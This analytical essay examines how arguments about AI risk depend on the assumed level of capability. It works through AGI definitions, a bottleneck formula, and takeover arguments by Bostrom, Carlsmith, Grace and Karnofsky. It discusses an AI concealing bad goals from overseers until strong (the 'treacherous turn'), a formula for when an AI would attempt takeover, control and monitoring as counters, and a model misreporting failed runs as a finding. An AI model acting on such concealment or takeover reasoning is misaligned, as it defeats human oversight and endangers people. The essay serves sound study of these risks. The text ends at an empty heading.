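# How Arguments About AI Risk and Benefit Depend on the Assumed Level of Capability

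## What a capability threshold is and how to find a hidden one

Some people claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could take control of the world, others that it could cure most diseases, and others that it will be an ordinary technology whose effects take decades to arrive. Many of these claims are about "advanced AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), terms that cover systems with very different capabilities. An argument that is sound for one of these systems can fail for another.

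Suppose Ann says that nobody could switch off an advanced AI that had turned against its owners, and Ben replies that the owners would simply unplug it. Ann is picturing a system that plans better than all the world's governments and companies together, while Ben is picturing software that does the work of a good accountant. If asked, Ann would agree that the owners could shut down the accounting software, and Ben may well concede that unplugging Ann's system wouldn't work. If he does, they agree about both systems and have been using "advanced AI" to mean different things.

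A *capability threshold* is the level of ability below which a premise of an argument is false or unsupported. Ann's argument has a high threshold because it needs an AI that can defeat the people trying to stop it. A threshold is *hidden* if the argument needs it but the author doesn't state it, or if it shifts from one premise to the next. A hidden threshold can change what people decide to do. In crisis exercises in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND.

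### Four levels of ability

Four levels are enough to separate most of the arguments:

- *Economically transformative AI* automates a large share of cognitive work and reshapes the economy, while people remain better at some necessary tasks.
- *Human-level AI* can do nearly any computer-based job about as well as a skilled person.
- *Moderately superhuman AI* is somewhat better than the best individual people in most fields, but not than humanity's combined efforts.
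- *Strongly superhuman AI* is far better than humanity's combined efforts in nearly every field that matters for power or science.

Economically transformative AI differs from human-level AI in that it leaves some tasks that people still do better. As long as the work requires at least one of those tasks, people keep some leverage over the whole process. Human-level AI removes that leverage for anything a person does at a keyboard, but not for physical work such as plumbing.

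The huge step from moderately to strongly superhuman AI is easy to miss because the word "superhuman" fits both. No engineer could build an airliner alone, and neither could a system somewhat better than the best engineer, because the job takes thousands of specialists, their suppliers, and decades of accumulated test results. So an argument in which an AI outdoes an entire industry or an army depends on either strongly superhuman AI or a great many copies of a weaker system.

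### What a single scale leaves out

All this treats ability as one quantity, an approximation that can be tested statistically. If one number summed up a model's ability, its score on any one benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) would track its scores on all the others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 language models on 14 benchmarks and looked for the single weighted sum that best accounts for the differences between models. On four tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, that sum accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models from September 2024 onward, when systems that reason at length before answering had arrived.

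The same statistic is typically 40–60% for human test-takers, so a single scale is a plausible idea. But the earlier figure comes from eight models and the later one from four, far too few to establish a trend. Part of the correlation also comes from newer models beating older ones at everything.

More recent models show the same unevenness, and which one is stronger depends on the task. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. When the index is limited to software engineering, Fable scored 167 and Astra 164. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design,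 law and biology. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

The scale also leaves out speed, number of copies and resources. A thousand copies of a human-level system, each working ten times as fast as a person, could do 10,000 person-years of work in one year if the work divides neatly, though no single copy would be cleverer than a skilled employee. A strongly superhuman system on one isolated computer, with no money and no laboratory, would have to get those things before it could do much in the world. It is clearest to use the level to describe the ability of a single system and to state the number of copies, the speed and the resources separately. Otherwise an argument that depends on a million copies will look like one that depends on a single system being exceptionally intelligent.

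### Definitions of AGI and transformative AI

The term *transformative AI* comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The definition specifies the AI's effects but not its capabilities. A moderately capable system might qualify if every office used it, while a far more capable one would not if it never left the laboratory. The fact that transformative AI will transform the economy is also true by definition, so it is not a forecast.

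Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, a framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, grades ability directly. It rates depth of performance separately from breadth and defines its levels by comparison with skilled adults. A "Competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one the top 10%, and a "Virtuoso" one the top 1%, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. As Aguilera Briones (2026) recounts in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the framework placed the leading language models of its day at the bottom level, "Emerging", and reserved "Competent" for what most people had meant by AGI. It doesn't specify exactly which tasks a system must master to count as general. Its scale also doesn't extend far enough for many arguments about takeover. The top level compares AI with individuals, so it includes both a system slightly better than every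 living person and one that outperforms all of humanity's institutions.

The most detailed of the three definitions comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025). *A Definition of AGI* counts an AI as AGI if its thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as a well-educated adult's. It scores this on ten abilities, worth 10% each, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard theory of human intelligence. The ten include mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

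Those full marks are the most the scale can record, because it ends at the level of a well-educated adult. It therefore cannot measure anything models have since achieved in mathematics, or distinguish human-level AI from any superhuman kind. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that the score does not directly predict automation and that the total can mislead. A system with perfect marks everywhere except a zero for memory storage would score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia.

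GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture. How much that zero lowers the overall score depends on how the marks are averaged. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives the ordinary average as 80 and the geometric mean, which multiplies the marks together and so falls further when one is low, as 6.3. (A strict geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero, so the paper must have replaced the zero with a tiny number.) An ordinary average is fair if strength in one part can make up for weakness in another, but if a job needs all the parts, the weakest one determines how well it can be done.

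Some arguments depend on one specific ability and hardly at all on the general level of capability. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could come before or after AGI, such as AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, AI that can run cyber campaigns against power grids, and AI that can carry out all of AI research by itself (how close present systems are to this last one depends on the measure). The threshold for an argument about engineered pandemics is therefore an ability in one branch of biology, and a general score is the wrong evidence for or against it. The same list defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains. It doesn't specify whether "humans" means each individual or all of them working together, which is the difference between moderately and strongly superhuman AI.

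Aguilera Briones calls such gaps hidden parameters: which humans, at which tasks, and under what conditions. To see how much they matter, he tested one claim against several families of definition: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but failed under those based on psychometric tests or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing labor. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the finding that the results differ by definition is more reliable than the individual results.

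The same thing happened in 2026 with stronger models. When GPT-6 Astra launched, one of OpenAI's leaders declared that AGI was here, according to the newsletter Latent Space. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, said "almost" of Anthropic's newest model. He at least states his standard, which is that AI must be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most jobs as a whole, and is a little below human-level AI as defined above.

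Another ambiguity concerns time, because a system can exist in a laboratory for years before it is widely used, and can be widely used before it has a visible effect on the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector took another two to four decades to rise. The delay may be shorter for AI because software spreads faster than wiring, but the distinction between existence, wide use and economic effect still applies.

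### The test for hidden thresholds

A reader can find the level of capability an argument needs by first writing out its premises until the conclusion follows from them. The reader can then keep the wording fixed, vary the AI's level of capability, and see which premise fails first.

Ann's argument, written out, has three premises. The AI steadily pursues some aim. A shutdown would stop it from achieving that aim. And the AI can foresee attempts at a shutdown and defeat them. The premise about the aim depends on how developers build the system more than on how strong it is, and the one about what a shutdown would do holds at nearly any level. So everything turns on whether the AI can win:

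- With economically transformative AI it cannot, or at least nobody has given a reason to think so, since people still perform tasks on which the system depends.
- A single human-level system faces a whole company of people as able as it is. The premise is unsupported unless Ann adds copies, speed or allies.
- For moderately superhuman AI the matter is open. The system outplays any one opponent, but not all of them together.
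- Strongly superhuman AI would win, given some access to the world, almost by definition.

Ben's reply also depends on assumptions, namely that the owners would notice the danger in time and would be able and willing to act. These assumptions hold only up to some level of capability, and fail once the AI can deceive the people watching it or the owners depend on it too much to give it up. The owners could become this dependent quite early, perhaps already with economically transformative AI, even if the AI isn't cunning. Reassuring arguments often hold only below some level of capability, whereas alarming ones hold only above one.

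If each premise *i* needs a capability level of at least *tᵢ*, the argument needs a level of at least the largest *tᵢ*. If some premises also fail above a maximum level *uⱼ*, the argument works only between the largest *tᵢ* and the smallest *uⱼ*. If the largest *tᵢ* is greater than the smallest *uⱼ*, the argument works at no level, even though each premise is true of some AI.

Authors handle their thresholds in three ways. Some *state* the level, as Mollick does. Others leave it *implied*, and a reader can work it out from what the premises require. For example, someone who writes that AI will soon replace nearly every remote employee is assuming human-level AI, even if they never use the phrase. An implied threshold is hidden, but it does no harm once a reader has identified it.

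An argument can fail when the level of capability it assumes shifts between premises. For example, someone might argue that researchers expect advanced AI within a few years, that advanced AI could outmaneuver all of humanity, and that humanity could therefore lose control within a few years. The forecasts behind the first premise are mostly about something like human-level AI, but the second premise needs strongly superhuman AI. Each premise is plausible at its own level, but the conclusion follows only if both refer to the same level. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has found that the classic arguments for AI takeover assume that takeover would be easy for the AI.) Even a small change in wording can change a forecast a great deal. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, and for "full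 automation of labor" it was 2116.

Reassuring arguments also shift from one capability level to another. For example, "Today's models make silly mistakes, so advanced AI will not be dangerous" uses evidence about current models to support a conclusion about more capable ones.

When a premise fails at some level of capability, the argument no longer supports its conclusion at that level, but the conclusion may still be true for another reason.

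### The bottleneck formula

Many arguments about benefits, and some about risks, depend on how much faster AI would make a process with many steps. A *bottleneck* is a step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the speed of the whole. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If a project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days of the work ten times faster (*f* = 0.9, *k* = 10), those 90 days shrink to 9 and the other 10 stay the same. The project then takes 19 days, a speed-up of about 5.3. As *k* grows without limit, the 90 days shrink towards zero but the other 10 remain, so the whole project can never run more than 10 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the point about parallel computers in 1967.

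| Share sped up (f) | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

With *f* at 0.9, going from a hundredfold to a thousandfold faster AI adds almost nothing to the overall speed. Raising *f* to 0.99 with the AI still at a hundredfold makes the whole process 50 times faster instead of 9. So whether a stronger AI can do new steps matters much more than how quickly it does the old ones. Economically transformative AI by definition leaves some necessary tasks to people, so its *f* is below 1. Strongly superhuman AI might avoid the slow step altogether, for instance by replacing an experiment with a calculation. Anyone who relies on a bottleneck therefore has to show that it remains at the level of capability under discussion, and dismissing it requires an explanation of how the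 AI gets past it.

The formula also assumes a fixed sequence of steps, but real organizations rearrange their work when part of it becomes much easier, so the answer is only a first estimate.

Estimating *f* is hard. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models regular tasks from their work at Epoch AI, and the leading models met 65% of the criteria that the researchers would apply to a human employee. That 65% can't be taken as *f*, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those outputs. A person would still have to find and repair the faults, and that time belongs in the part of the work that AI does not speed up. Much of the 65% may also come from the easier criteria.

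### Where the models of late 2026 stand

The best AI systems are already beyond the human level in parts of mathematics. An OpenAI system proved a result in Yang–Mills theory, the physics behind the forces inside the atomic nucleus, and physicists appointed by the company had affirmed the computer-checked version by November 12, as Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*. The written proof is 1,147 pages long. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems concerns Yang–Mills theory, and in a 2025 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving any of the seven by 2040. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and helped solve long-open problems. On this evidence alone, one might call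 the models moderately superhuman.

Results on ordinary office work suggest a lower level of capability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November on tasks from Epoch. None met the staff standard on any task, including the two models in the title, which top Epoch's own index. Judgment seems to be the main weakness. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so tight that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then treated those failures as a key finding about the models under test. Mollick saw a milder lapse of judgment in Fable 5.2, which built an accurate but joyless course website and did not detect that it was joyless. Human-level AI can do nearly any computer-based job, and these models cannot yet, so the best single placement for them is at or just below economically transformative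 AI, although their best work in mathematics is in the superhuman range. Hong's November result makes them look slightly weaker than they are, because Epoch had already dropped one task from the October set after Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step.

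## Takeover by one AI far beyond human ability

The classic argument about AI takeover concerns a single system far stronger than any model of late 2026. *Takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented the argument in a 2014 book, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, wrote its best-known popular version in 2025. Both books are explicitly about superintelligence, but it is less clear how capable a superintelligence must be for the argument to work.

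### Bostrom's version

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, draws a comparison with gorillas. Their future now depends more on what people do than on anything gorillas do, because people are cleverer. A machine that surpassed human brains in general intelligence would put people in the gorillas' place. Written out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People will build a machine far more intelligent than they are.
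2. The machine will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in power large enough to secure control of the world against all opposition.
3. High intelligence can go with almost any goal, so the machine won't have humane goals just because it is clever.
4. Survival, resources and power are useful for almost any final goal. This is the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, parts of which researchers have tried to prove mathematically.
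5. The machine's makers will fail to give it goals that are safe in something so powerful. They get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences.

If all five hold, the machine takes over and stays in control.

If the claims about goals apply at all, they apply even to fairly modest planners, but the claim about a decisive strategic advantage requires a machine that can beat everyone at once. In his preface, Bostrom asks only that the machine surpass human brains, and a system slightly better than the best scientists would meet that condition. The definition in *Superintelligence* is stricter, since the machine must greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. But like the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues use, it doesn't specify whether the machine must outdo each person or all people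 together.

The gorilla comparison makes it easy to miss the gap between surpassing one person and surpassing humanity. Humans subdued gorillas collectively, with rifles, roads and farms that took millions of people to produce. To have the same advantage over humanity, an AI would have to outdo a whole civilization, so the comparison supports the conclusion about takeover only for strongly superhuman AI.

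Bostrom argues for the claim that a clever machine could become unbeatable. He has chapters on how fast a machine might improve itself, whether the front-runner would get far ahead of its rivals, and which skills matter most for gaining power. He also names the advantage his argument needs, so critics can dispute a specific claim.

Whether an AI has a decisive strategic advantage depends on its opposition as well as its ability. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The capability one AI would need to take over therefore rises as everyone else's defenses improve, including defenses that run on weaker AI.

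Part of Bostrom's argument also applies to AIs below that level. In one of his examples, an AI whose goal is to please its sponsor works out that the surest method is to turn the sponsor into a grinning idiot. Nobody could stop an AI that already had a decisive strategic advantage, but Bostrom writes that a weaker one may conceal the idea until it is strong enough to act on it. He calls this the *treacherous turn*. If he is right, an AI's good behavior while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong.

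Hiding a plan takes much less ability than conquering the world, but it does take some. The AI has to know that people are watching it, predict what they would do if they discovered the plan, and conceal it in every test they set. One slip may be enough to expose the plan, even after its overseers have missed it many times.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) focuses less on the philosophy of goals than on how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI's outputs score well, rather than writing goals into it, and nobody can read the resulting goals off the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who love sweet food and invent sugar-free sweeteners.

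They argue that a superintelligence made this way would pursue strange goals that a world full of flourishing people would do little to advance. It would have uses for the matter and energy that people live on, and a reason to stop them from building a rival. People would lose the resulting conflict. Nobody could learn from the mistake, because the decisive test would come only once an AI was strong enough to kill everyone. The authors conclude that governments should ban building superintelligence.

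The introduction describes machine intelligence that is smarter than humanity collectively, which is strongly superhuman AI. But a few lines later it uses "superintelligence" for any AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, and a moderately superhuman system comes close to meeting that description. The claim that people would lose is well supported only if the AI is smarter than humanity collectively.

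The book's long illustrative story starts at a still lower level of capability. Its AI, Sable, is well short of superintelligence when it escapes from its developer, and for a long time it relies on stealth, money and many copies of itself. This is an argument about the number of copies, and it has a different capability threshold.

Their premise about goals does not require such high capability. If training instills the wrong goals in a superintelligence, it can do the same in a weak model, where the mistake is survivable and researchers can study it. The conclusion therefore follows only if the same system has both bad goals and overwhelming power, and if it differs so much from weaker systems that repairs which worked on them fail on it.

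### When takeover would be worth attempting

Suppose an AI does have strange goals and some chance of taking over. It might still not try. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, asks what has to be true before an attempt is rational from the AI's own point of view, and gives roughly four conditions:

- *Planning.* The AI searches over plans, picks one and sticks to it, and a takeover is among the plans it considers.
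- *Goals about outcomes.* It cares, at least a little, about causing some result in the world.
- *A long enough horizon.* An AI that must fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that needs a month.
- *Favorable incentives.* All things considered, its best takeover plan beats its best peaceful alternative.

Carlsmith thinks developers are already trying to build systems that meet the conditions on planning and goals. An assistant that could run a company, or finish a week-long coding project alone, would have to meet them. He is less sure about how far ahead the systems' goals would extend. The classic arguments often assume an AI that cares about the whole future of the universe. Customers may want help over months or years, but hardly anyone asks for an AI like that.

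Most of the difficulty lies in the incentives. Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, illustrates them with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and thinks she has a 50% chance of success. If she succeeded, she would get about $10 million but have to live on the run. If she failed, she might be arrested. She would also have to lie and steal, which she dislikes, and she already has a job that she may quite enjoy.

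The same considerations apply to an AI, and they fit into a short formula. Let *s* be the value the AI places on a successful takeover, *f* the value it places on a failed one, and *b* the value of its best peaceful alternative. Let *c* be the cost, by its own standards, of doing things it is averse to along the way, such as deceiving or killing people. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* − *c* on average. That is more than *b* when

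p > (b + c − f) / (s − f)

The AI's chance of success has to exceed the right-hand side. The invented numbers below show how much this threshold can change.

| The AI's situation | s | f | b | c | Bar for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does fairly well in peace, some aversion to harmful acts | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Gets almost nothing from peace, no aversions | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| As in the top row, but a failed attempt would be terrible for it | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
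| Prospers by trade, and a war would destroy part of the prize | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.13 (never) |

Suppose two AIs are equally capable, and each has a 30% chance of succeeding at a takeover. The one that does fairly well in peace won't attempt it, but the one that gets almost nothing from peace will. So there is no single level of capability at which takeover becomes worthwhile, because that also depends on the AI's goals.

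The classic argument avoids all this with a very strong premise, which Carlsmith reconstructs as the claim that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, with a very high probability of success, and by a very wide variety of methods. If success is practically certain, the AI can ignore how bad failure would be. If there are many routes, it can find one that avoids whatever it is averse to. For example, an AI with a firm rule against lying might find a way to take over without doing anything it defines as lying. With *p* = 1 and *c* = 0, the inequality reduces to *s* > *b*, so the AI only has to prefer ruling the world slightly to its best alternative.

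Carlsmith notes that this is somewhat stronger than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which must be sufficient for world domination but need not offer many ways of achieving it. The classic argument's stated premise is that the AI could win, but its reasoning about what the AI would choose also requires an unstated premise, that the AI would have to give up almost nothing to win.

One of Bostrom's examples shows how small the risk of failure would have to be. An AI with the task of making at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can repeatedly check that the paperclip exists. Suppose it is already 99.9% sure (*b* = 0.999), and control of the world would bring this to practically 100%. If a failed attempt would end with the paperclip destroyed (*f* = 0), the AI needs a better than 99.9% chance of winning, so the risk of failure must be below 0.1%. Carlsmith remarks that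 even a 1% risk of that outcome would make the plan look less appealing, and 1% is ten times this limit.

Easy takeover doesn't guarantee that *s* > *b* either. Someone might gladly accept a flourishing kingdom as a gift but not want one they had to destroy to get. Someone who cares about both a paperclip and their family might skip a month-long conquest to stay at home. A defender of the argument can reply that a strong enough AI would capture the kingdom intact, or take over without losing time for other things it values, but each reply raises the level of capability that the argument needs.

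The claim about goals also has a statistical version, that most possible goals would favor takeover. Carlsmith, crediting Ben Garfinkel, replies that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but this is no reason to expect a particular car not to work, because somebody chose how to arrange its parts. He thinks it is an open question whether training gives developers that much choice over an AI's goals.

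### The exchange that followed

Carlsmith's post drew several replies on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites where many people in AI safety publish. The LessWrong user RobertM accepted the framework but disputed the likely numbers. He expected misaligned AIs to see almost no value in their best peaceful alternatives, because their values would hardly overlap with human ones and people couldn't credibly promise them a share of the future. This corresponds to the 5% row of the table. If he is right, the danger starts at a much lower level of capability than the classic argument suggests, because an AI would attempt a takeover at odds no sensible person would accept.

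But an AI that chooses peace can still attempt a takeover later. If it has a 5% chance of success today and expects a 50% chance next year, it does better to behave well for a year, which raises *b* and makes an early attempt less likely. This is the treacherous turn again, and it gives people more time but less warning. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month doesn't have this reason to wait.

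The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's post the next day, gave reasons why takeover might appeal less to an AI. He argued that an AI with alien values could sell its labor, grow rich legally and buy a huge number of paperclips. War, by contrast, is wasteful and risky, and other AIs would have their own reasons to resist an AI that tried to take over. When someone replied that he was only denying that takeover would be easy, Barnett disagreed, saying that a takeover could be easy and still leave the AI with one paperclip fewer than a compromise would. That case corresponds to the last row of the table, where no chance of success is high enough to make takeover worthwhile.

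Barnett's argument is strongest when there are many AIs with roughly matched abilities, because fighting would be destructive and trade would benefit both sides. It is weaker when applied to the single, unmatched AI of the classic argument. Such an AI would barely have to fight, so conquest would destroy little of what it wanted, while peace would leave it with only a share of the world's resources. If it always has a use for more, it would do better by taking everything, but an AI with modest wants may gain too little from conquest to bother. People with different values don't constantly overthrow one another, as Barnett pointed out, but they are also close enough in ability that any one person would have almost no chance of overthrowing the rest.

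He granted that his objection doesn't cover a lawful, peaceful takeover in which people hand over control voluntarily.

Another critic complained that Carlsmith was largely repeating a point philosophers had already made. David Thorstad had objected in 2023 that more power would also help toddlers and toads achieve their goals, which doesn't show that they will try to disempower humanity. Dmitri Gallow had observed that being a billionaire would serve his ends, yet he was not at all likely to try to become one. Much of this criticism targeted Carlsmith's own earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which argues in six steps that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Its premises are about "relevantly powerful" systems, a phrase that can refer to whatever level of capability each step requires. A system powerful enough to seek power in damaging ways may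 still be far too weak to disempower everyone, and the report makes the claim about disempowerment in a separate premise.

Carlsmith replied that the report did discuss how an AI's circumstances affect its incentives, and the critic withdrew the charge. But Carlsmith accepted that the report's treatment of instrumental convergence was one of its weakest parts. He wrote that he knows of no "very clean argument" for expecting AIs to seek power in harmful ways if they can't take over very easily by many methods. There is instead a list of difficulties, which becomes more worrying the easier takeover gets.

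This is a large and fair concession, but it doesn't show that weaker AIs are safe. The earlier report also contains a good reply to Gallow. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. Power-seeking that looks irrational when power takes great effort to gain can become common as the effort required falls.

### Whether slightly superhuman ability is enough

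The arguments so far leave the chance of a successful takeover unspecified. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, asks what an estimate of that chance would be based on. She defines superhuman AI as somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and doubts that this level of capability is enough to overpower humanity.

People owe their power mostly to knowledge and tools that others built up over generations. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the century's great mathematicians, working on it. So an AI somewhat smarter than one person shouldn't be able to invent better weapons than such a project did. Grace estimates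 that anyone who expects it to is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

Clever people don't rule the rest, either. Someone with an IQ of 130 apparently earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, which is useful but does not lead to world domination. Power also takes money, allies, legal rights and other people's trust, and an AI might start with none of them. Its owners would probably collect whatever it earned. Grace points to chess, where the gap between the best and worst human players is very large, to answer the objection that humans are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much.

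Grace rewrites the whole argument for takeover with "corporation" in place of "AI", and most of it still seems plausible. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to align those goals perfectly with human welfare, and large corporations do things far beyond any individual's ability. Yet they cause real problems without ending the world. Defenders of the argument can point out that corporations consist of people, who restrain them. Grace replies that defenders must then add this difference to the argument and show that it matters. A corporation is more capable than any individual but less capable than the rest of society combined, which makes it the closest existing thing to a moderately superhuman agent.

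Grace's essay also offers some of the best answers to its own objection. AI systems can read most of what people have written down, and they probably coordinate better than people do, so they may acquire civilization's knowledge faster than any human newcomer. Grace's best guess is that they would do well at both acquiring knowledge and coordinating. They might also be very persuasive, which would create a constant risk that people would willingly hand them power.

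A footnote in the essay gives a stronger answer. Some achievements depend on the best single mind and hardly at all on how many people are working. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10, then society as a whole can't solve a 10 either. The first AI that can solve a 10 has outdone everyone, even though it is only slightly better than the best human. The AI proof in Yang–Mills theory is a real example. A system that could outdo the world's physicists on one problem arrived when the leading models still fell short of the standard expected of staff in an ordinary research group.

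The objection therefore depends on whether the skills that win conflicts are more like mathematics, where one person can solve a problem alone, or the Manhattan Project, which needed thousands of people and large factories. Finding a software flaw may be like proving a hard theorem. Building an army, or keeping a power grid running after a coup, takes factories, supply chains and many workers. A slightly superhuman AI could well carry out a major cyberattack and then be unable to keep any of what it gained.

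Two other replies start with a single AI that is only slightly superhuman. One is that it could run as a very large number of copies, and the other is that it could improve itself until it is more than slightly superhuman. Both are serious possibilities, but each needs its own evidence.

### How the argument fares at each level

As with Ann's argument, economically transformative AI depends too much on people to take over alone, and its chance of success is probably below even the 5% bar. The worry about concealment still applies at this level. A system with bad goals might already be able to hide them, and its developers might then build a stronger version.

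A single human-level system might steal, sabotage its owner's work or help a human with a coup. To take control of the world, it would need copies of itself, speed or allies, which neither Ann's argument nor the classic argument provides.

With moderately superhuman AI, the outcome is uncertain, and the AI's goals matter most. Takeover isn't easy at this level, so the simple condition *s* > *b* no longer applies and every term of the inequality matters again. An AI that gets nothing from peace might risk a takeover attempt that a more contented AI would not. Developers can also influence these terms. Carlsmith separates *motivation control*, which shapes what an AI wants, from *option control*, which shapes what it is able to do. For example, training an AI to be more averse to deception raises *c*, and better monitoring lowers *p*. Neither kind of control has to be perfect, as long as together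 they keep the chance of success below the level at which the AI would attempt takeover.

The classic argument for AI takeover works when the AI is strongly superhuman. With no comparable opponent, such an AI would very probably win. Because it would also have many ways to win, its aversions would restrain it less. Whether it would want to take over still depends on its goals, but a slight preference for ruling would be enough. Carlsmith's best guess is that even a system that barely counts as superintelligent could easily break out of today's containment, and that several routes to takeover would then be plausible.

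He doubts, however, that such an AI would arrive in a world like today's. Slightly weaker AIs would already exist, in the same company and in rival ones, and would have worked on security, monitoring and competing systems. It isn't clear how much advantage one superintelligence would have over many fast copies of a system only somewhat better than people. Carlsmith thinks it may well be possible to avoid a single AI with a decisive strategic advantage, but his optimism depends on the work of those other powerful AIs. If they joined the strongest one, or each stopped taking instructions from people, humanity could lose control even if no system were far ahead of the rest.

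## Takeover by a large population of human-level AIs

AIs no smarter than people might still overpower humanity if there were enough copies of them. Holden Karnofsky made this case in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He means "defeat" literally, with everyone killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. His argument assumes human-level AI, which can do roughly the same intellectual tasks as a person and anything a remote worker could do from a computer.

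Karnofsky asks only whether AIs could defeat humanity if, for some weird reason, people kept building AIs that worked together to overthrow it. He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization over the internet. Such a population would be alarming even if none of its members were cleverer than the cleverest people on Earth.

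### Karnofsky's estimate of the number of copies

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Once the first human-level AI exists, its developer could use the same amount of computing power to run copies instead. The number that could run for a year is

copies = training compute / (compute per second per copy × 3.15 × 10⁷)

where 3.15 × 10⁷ is the number of seconds in a year. The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation.

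Karnofsky bases his inputs on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the brain. He assumes that training the AI, in about 2036, takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running each copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years, or run 317 million copies for one year. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

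At first, then, the copies would not outnumber people. Karnofsky expects them to earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it, until there are billions. (Whether their research would also make each copy cleverer is a separate question.)

Karnofsky's estimate of the number of copies depends heavily on its inputs. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, and that training uses ten times the compute she expected to be available in 2036. Her central figures for that year would give only about 3 million copies. Karnofsky points out that her central forecast also has human-level AI arriving later and needing more compute to train, which would push the number above his own. By the same reasoning, if human-level AI turns out to need little compute to train, that compute will run fewer copies.

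### The same sum with 2026 figures

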